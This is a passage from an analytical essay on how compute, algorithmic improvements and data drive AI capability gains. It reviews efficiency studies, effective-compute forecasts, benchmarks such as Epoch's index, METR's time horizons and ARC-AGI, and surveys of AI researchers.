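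The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older network design, but the measured figure was 7.9. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total gain to a factor of about 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

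Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at one fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. By contrast, a transformer without several of the improvements made since 2017 gained from extra compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

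A small difference in these rates has large effects. Suppose the error of an old method falls with the 0.05 power of compute, and that of a new method with the 0.10 power. With 10 units of compute, the new method matches the old one with 100, making it ten times as efficient. With 1,000 units, it matches the old one with a million, making it a thousand times as efficient. The measured gain has grown a hundredfold without any change to either method.

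Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at that scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, sized as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

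The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the changes in the first two rows, whose benefits grow with compute. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

These figures are uncertain. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers had to extrapolate their results by about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also do better if developers tuned them as carefully as transformers. But the two changes still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's rates is 25% larger or smaller than measured. The transformer's advantage also grew within the tested range, which is direct evidence that the earlier statistical estimates lacked.

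Better data could also explain the missing gains. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Developers now filter their training text heavily and have strong models write some of it. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so they can't say how much of the remaining gap better data explains.

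Their results are a serious problem for anyone who treats hardware and algorithms as independent causes. They calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same series stays about twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero. A forecaster who measures against the LSTM would report rapid algorithmic progress, but most of it would come from growing compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. Similarly, pruning in chess saves more work the deeper the hardware lets a program search.

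### How forecasters build effective compute

Forecasters usually multiply the factors anyway. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, it would increase by a factor of ten billion.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. With Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 for algorithms, the yearly product could be anything from about 4 to about 190. After five years, effective compute would have grown 740-fold at the low end and 230 billion-fold at the high end. Genewein and colleagues also attribute efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly the opposite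 for language models. If they are right, the factor of 3 for algorithms depends partly on the growth in hardware and spending that the other two factors already count.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, get a higher rate. They multiply 4.5-fold growth in training compute by 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which gives more than 10-fold a year. Multiplying by another 3 for improvements after the main training, such as better prompting and tool use, brings the total to more than 30-fold. This last factor comes from an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. In a footnote, they warn that the inputs are complementary, so forecasters cannot simply extrapolate many factors of ten from growth in only one of them. That warning applies to any forecast in which software keeps improving while hardware stands still.

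Multiplying the factors gives an amount of calculation, which forecasters still have to relate to intelligence. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a well-known forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which ranks all AI systems by the effective compute needed to train them and assumes that more effective compute means more intelligence. For algorithms, this is partly true by definition, because researchers count a method as more efficient only if it performs better with the same compute. But they measure performance on particular tests. A change might be worth ten times the compute for predicting text but only twice the compute for planning a project, and a single figure for effective compute would not show the difference.

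### From preschooler to expert

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential attempt to translate effective compute into human terms. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between GPT-2 and GPT-4, with hardware and algorithms each adding about half an order of magnitude a year.

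He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. A second jump of the same size would probably take models from the level of a high school student to outperforming people with PhDs. He separately counted the gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that keep a trained model from using its abilities, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason before it answers. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

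Lawfare called the comparison between GPT-4 and a bright high school student a leap of faith, and Aschenbrenner described such comparisons as flawed but informative. His forecast relies on them as more than a loose analogy, because it assumes that multiplying compute by the same factor always produces the same size of step from one school stage toward the next. But school stages measure age and education, and the step from high school student to expert may not take the same increase in compute as the step from preschooler to high school student. GPT-4 also didn't fit any one stage. It could recall facts from more fields than any professor, but it couldn't work on a project alone for a week, which many high school students can do.

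Results since 2024 support the forecast better than they support the reasoning behind it. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best model answered about 60% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with about 80% for people with PhDs in the relevant field. He expected models to catch up within a generation or two, and by 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that models had overtaken the experts. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts among the achievements of 2026, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They also cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Much of this work would be demanding for an expert, but computers can check many of the results in these fields, so the achievements are weaker evidence about work where nobody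 can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can judge the forecast about AI researchers until its deadline at the end of 2027.

On the *Rosetta Stone* paper's scale, capability rose by 1.05 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in about two and a half years. With the average k, a developer would have needed about 500 times the compute to get the same gain from hardware alone. This rough estimate equals 2.7 orders of magnitude, or slightly more than one a year, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expected from hardware and algorithms combined.

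But GPT-5's score includes the benefit of longer reasoning, which he had counted separately as unhobbling. On the same scale, o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time. Epoch AI also notes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. The new abilities arrived roughly on his schedule, but new ways of training and running models contributed more to them, and the size of the training runs less, than one would expect from simply counting orders of magnitude.

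### Whether ideas can replace compute

Algorithmic progress itself requires both new ideas and the compute to test them. If ideas and compute are substitutes, good researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments carefully. If they are complements, extra researchers soon have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. This is roughly the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

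Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses six times as much compute per employee. Their other model counts near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the company's largest training runs, instead of raw compute. As those runs grew, such experiments became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers could make no extra progress without more of these experiments.

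Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need compute in general or large experiments in particular. The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

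Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that ideas can replace a great deal of compute. He starts from a standard economic formula:

Speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labor, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so while K stays at 1 the speed can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are and however clever they are. For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's speed.

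| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Fastest progress with today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's speed |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch had cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Davidson thinks a limit of six is implausibly low for AI research and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software, while a washing machine factory has fewer such options. Manufacturing data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

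Most of these are good reasons to distrust an estimate of ρ based on factories, but they don't establish a better one. Davidson bases his own range largely on conversations with AI researchers about how fast progress could go. The table also shows that the limit is sensitive to ρ, rising from 32 to 1,024 when ρ moves from −0.2 to −0.1.

His reply to the point about near-frontier experiments is stronger. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer experiments near that size. If progress had depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

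Two later models make the question more precise without answering it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for training and for running models as separate inputs, and a shortage of any of them could hold back progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research per unit of compute from AI that can take over research tasks that only people could do before. A company whose AI uses compute very efficiently could still have to wait for people to do the tasks that the AI can't.

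Whitfill and Wu's models and Davidson's formula assume that extra compute either speeds up research or at least does no harm, so they can't test the weak claim that more compute helps researchers find better methods sooner. Evidence for that claim has to come from how researchers make discoveries. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the crux is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues worry that a method whose benefits grow with compute may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large computers could overlook it. Yet their own experiments detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which two designs to compare. Researchers with a hundred untested ideas would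 need compute to run a similar series of experiments for each one.

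## What measurements of current systems show

A developer can raise a model's test score by using more compute, using a better method, or training it on questions like those in the test. To show that a model has gained general cognitive ability, researchers need evidence that it also improves on tasks its developer did not prepare it for. That evidence is hard to get because companies keep most of their training data secret.

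### One factor or many

If models that do well at mathematics also do well at programming and biology, one underlying ability might explain all three, as Spearman proposed for people. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for such a factor in the scores of dozens of language models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about 80% of the variance. Within a family of models built by the same method, it rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, much as the middle claim predicts.

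Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* later analyzed newer and more varied tests, including some in which models operate computers. The first component captured about half the variance, similar to the share psychologists usually find for people. Every test had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly even. In a separate analysis of 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

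Other studies have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, and one by Ilić that found a single factor. The number depends partly on which tests researchers include, and nobody has established which set of tests would cover everything an AI system might do.

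The correlations could also arise without any shared ability. Suppose programming and medical diagnosis require unrelated skills, and developers buy more training data for both every year. Models from 2023 might score 20% on tests of both skills, and models from 2026 might score 80%. The scores would correlate almost perfectly, even though training in one skill never helped with the other. Epoch AI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations.

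Epoch distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, from a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. It finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a smaller component that is barely distinguishable from noise. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it and GPT-5 was near the other. The Claude models were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and that work apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

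More compute could keep raising every score in either world. But in the contingent world, developers would also need suitable training data for each new kind of task, and a model's scores on existing tests would be weak evidence of how well it would do on a task nobody had thought to train it for.

### Epoch's index

Epoch combines scores from dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the statistical method from the *Rosetta Stone* paper to place all AI models on one scale. The method also estimates how difficult each test is, so Epoch can compare two AI models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they were given.

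Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and claims it captures "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". Epoch chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum score, but Epoch needs a steady supply of harder tests, because a test that every leading model passes cannot show which is more capable.

| Model | Released | Index |
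|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The first and last values come from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. According to the site, earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 the rate was about 19 points a year, but much of that came from a jump in November that may be a one-off.

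The index can't prove that a general ability exists, because it is built on the assumption that one does. Albanie, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, writes that the team "bravely assumed" something like Spearman's g. The index fits the separate scores closely, which lends some support to that assumption, but shared training could produce the same fit.

Epoch also holds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis disputes such readings in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that modeling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The index is therefore good evidence that models keep improving on a wide range of tests, but much weaker evidence about whether intelligence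 is growing steadily, speeding up or slowing down.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

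A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR also warns that its human times are for people new to a project. Someone who already knows the software would often need less time.

The best model's horizon rose from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to about three and a half hours in August 2025, with GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours, but the range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's tasks were too short to measure such a model properly, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

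The estimates had already proved sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Correcting a statistical mistake in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

Even accurate time horizons would be hard to read as a scale of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR had assumed. Developers can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours,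 though both are tenfold gains. The leading models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their rapid progress in those years was less impressive than it looked.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task, no task involves working with other people, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic checks were used.

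When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would multiply the horizon by about 28, to roughly 100 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. His comparison covers only a few months at one company, but it concerns the kind of work forecasters want to predict.

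METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train models on work that a computer can check. If much of the recent improvement comes from such training, and only part of it carries over to other work, we would expect this pattern.

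### ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3

Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a test-taker learns. The test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o, released in 2024 and trained with far more compute, solved about 5%. For several years, the test was therefore good evidence that larger language models were gaining skill without getting much better at learning new things.

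Reasoning models changed that. After o3's success in late 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, introduced a harder second version in 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on it, and GPT-5.2, released four weeks later, scored 52.9%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. A more expensive version of GPT-5.2 scored above 90% on the original version.

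Small systems also did surprisingly well. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which strictly limited compute, solved 24% of the second version's puzzles at $0.20 each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), some networks with only 7 million parameters were competitive. They learned from the puzzles alone, with no earlier training on text. These results came from better methods rather than more compute, but a network trained only on grids can't do anything else.

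The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, whereas the leading models scored below 1% at first. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, meaning the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each setting for reasoning effort:

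| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best scores differ by 37 points even though the trained model is the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The better runs were also cheaper. Improving how people run a model can therefore make it more capable and cheaper to use without more training compute.

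Which score to quote depends on the question. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so Astra's 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Many reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which greatly exaggerated the progress between them. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already reported that preserved reasoning and condensed histories tripled Sol's score. For comparing Astra with people, the adapter seems fairer, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

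Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests Astra is not the only model whose score depends heavily on the harness.

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. By this measure it learned from less experience than people did, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence. But its best run cost as much as nearly 1,500 human attempts, since ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted.

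The result still doesn't show whether Chollet's other condition is met, because his definition adjusts for what a system already knows, and outsiders can't tell how many similar games OpenAI used in training. Another company's model, Gemini 3, had probably seen many similar puzzles before it was tested. In 2025, ARC Prize's testers noticed that it referred to the puzzles' correct colors while reasoning, although they had shown it only numbers.

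Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested people might later regard Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra has this ability. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

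### A better model from a smaller training run

In 2025, Epoch researchers estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was much better, by about as much as leading models usually improve in a year on the *Rosetta Stone* paper's scale. At the paper's average rate, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed roughly 28 times its training compute to match GPT-5.

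This is a clear counterexample to the idea that training compute alone determines how intelligent a model is. But OpenAI still relied on compute. It had previously spent so little on reinforcement learning that it could increase this stage many times over at a moderate cost, and doing so was quicker and cheaper on a smaller model than on one the size of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also uses more compute on hard questions by reasoning at length. Epoch expected training runs to grow again once developers could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so cheaply.

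Finding the method also took compute. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models. The training run for GPT-5 may have been smaller, but the research behind it was expensive. This fits the weak claim, that compute helps researchers find better methods, although nobody knows how many of those experiments were necessary.

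Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe the industry's progress in 2025 as largely independent of larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% in less than a year. They conclude that researchers probably have other clever techniques still to discover. They also note that the gains were most striking where answers are easy to check.

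METR's investigation of Anthropic in late 2026 found that, from October 2025, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own version of Epoch's index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing, so this finding applies only to the acceleration, not to the improvement as a whole. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called the figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real gains.

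Longer reasoning also doesn't account for all the recent progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, when made to answer without writing out any reasoning, could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. Based on trends up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to reach only about 7 minutes by 2028. The trained network itself had become much more capable, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that came from compute, data or method.

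### Strong results next to failures

Gains in the headline figures don't always mean gains in reliability. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly below that of an earlier OpenAI model. A company that needed dependable work would therefore have seen no improvement over the earlier model. A project with many stages is even less likely to be finished without a mistake, because each stage can introduce one.

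Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same model can find one task trivial and another impossible even when both would take an expert the same time. People's abilities vary across tasks too, but a single measure of general ability would miss much of this variation in models.

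Some weaknesses have shrunk quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that models could not reliably handle even low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that in September 2026 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of realistic office tasks. A newer version scored 5.2 points higher on the office tasks at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's own figures in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models still fail at many ordinary work tasks.

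The strongest models still have other weaknesses. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, measures how often a model that doesn't know an answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 51% of such cases, which is a large improvement on 92% but still too high for a reliable source of advice.

Models also have trouble with continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters once they release it. An assistant that makes a mistake on Monday can avoid it on Tuesday only if its notes or instructions cover that mistake. Preserving Astra's reasoning between moves helped it greatly within a game but did not change the model for the next one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test on which current models struggle to learn from experience. The same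 issue reported a best score of 56% on MirrorCode, where models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes over weeks. A model can evidently do much skilled work without learning on the job as a new employee would.

### The sceptics and those who expect scale to suffice

Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks and was long Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, partly because their errors compound. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each token, it has a 37% chance of producing 100 tokens without an error and almost no chance of producing 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. That assumption is wrong for current reasoning models, which often write many thousands of tokens and still reach the right answer because they can notice and correct mistakes.

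LeCun's other argument is about knowledge of the physical world. In 2022 he predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models soon answered such questions correctly. He can reply that describing a push is easier than controlling a robot's hand, and none of the tests above measures physical skill. Astra's results are more relevant to his view that intelligence requires a model of how the world works. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact rules for how each game's objects behaved and used them to plan, which is a kind of world model, though the world it describes is very simple.

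The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on unfamiliar problems and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he doubted that larger networks would solve this. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the care METR took with its tasks but called measuring their difficulty by how long they take humans a flawed premise. Fithian's finding about short tasks partly supports him. Models' false answers and poor judgment on open-ended work also fit his criticism, but progress since 2022 does not appear to have stalled.

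Astra's behavior makes Marcus's argument about symbols harder to assess. When researchers let it run code while playing, it wrote its own maze solvers, search programs and models of each game. Marcus could fairly count this as a network relying on symbolic tools. A supporter of scaling could answer that the trained network wrote these tools when it needed them, so nobody had to build them in. If so, researchers may not need to add symbols by hand as an alternative to training larger networks.

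Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading promoter of scaling, now calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that is giving way to an age of research. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has less talent for other work than a student who practiced for 100 hours. METR found that models improved quickly on checkable tasks but produced no useful test designs, as his comparison would lead us to expect. Astra's quick learning in unfamiliar games is evidence against his view, unless it had practiced on many similar games.

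Albanie expects compute to be enough, or nearly so. He cites the history of computer vision and the rise in METR's horizon from about 5 minutes to almost 5 hours in less than two years. Later models continued that rise, so his forecast of no plateau has held so far. But developers changed the training method during those two years, so we can't tell from the rise what compute alone would have achieved. Genewein and colleagues, who include Albanie, are more cautious. They write that growth in effective compute may produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities.

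Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a broader version of this view, which he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. He thinks clever techniques matter much less than the amount of compute, the quantity and variety of data, and a training objective that keeps working as developers scale it up. GPT-5's smaller training run does not refute this hypothesis, because it includes data and objectives as well as compute. Amodei expects reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks to produce general skill, as training on a wide range of text did earlier. If he is right, models should get better even at tasks they have not specifically practiced, such as designing useful tests of AI.

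## What AI researchers say in surveys

LeCun, Sutskever and Amodei are only three people, and each has founded a company whose success depends partly on his being right. Surveys show how common their opinions are among the thousands of researchers who publish in the field. They can't show what compute does to a machine, because they collect opinions rather than experimental results. Several surveys have included direct questions about hardware and algorithms, and some of the forecasts in them are now old enough to check.

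### Half the hardware progress, or half the ideas

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace, who had earlier compiled the records of algorithmic progress in chess and other fields, ran a survey with colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere. They contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes questions about how the previous decade might have gone differently.

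In one question, respondents read that the price of computing had fallen 20-fold and estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed if it had fallen only 5-fold. In another, they considered "half as much progress in AI algorithms", which they could picture as insights coming half as often. The other three questions were about halving the work on training data, the funding and the researchers' effort. Each person saw three of the five questions. The group repeated the questions in a 2022 survey, which drew 738 responses, a response rate of 17%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Again, only some respondents saw each question.

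| Imagined change | Answers in 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% | 50% |
| Half the work on training data | 71 | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% |

The third round, in October 2023, was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. Hardware again ranked first among the five inputs, but algorithms had fallen to the bottom, alongside researcher effort. The success of ever larger language models may have changed researchers' minds. But the answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the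 common view that cheap computing is the main cause of progress.

The 60% for hardware does not measure hardware's share of the progress. If the five inputs made separate contributions that added up to all the progress, the losses from halving each in turn would total 50%. If every input were indispensable, so that halving any one of them halved progress, the losses would total 250%. The 2022 medians add up to 220%. Some of the excess over 50% is double counting, since funding pays for both researchers and computers, but the answers are closer to the second case, in which hardware and ideas depend on each other, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers.

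The hardware figure is also surprisingly high. Suppose hardware were the only cause of progress. If each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount of progress, a 5-fold fall in price would produce 54% as much as a 20-fold fall, a loss of 46%. If progress were proportional to computing per dollar, the loss would be 75%. The median of 60% therefore suggests that many respondents thought the returns to hardware were better than logarithmic, or that they gave a rough impression without doing the calculation.

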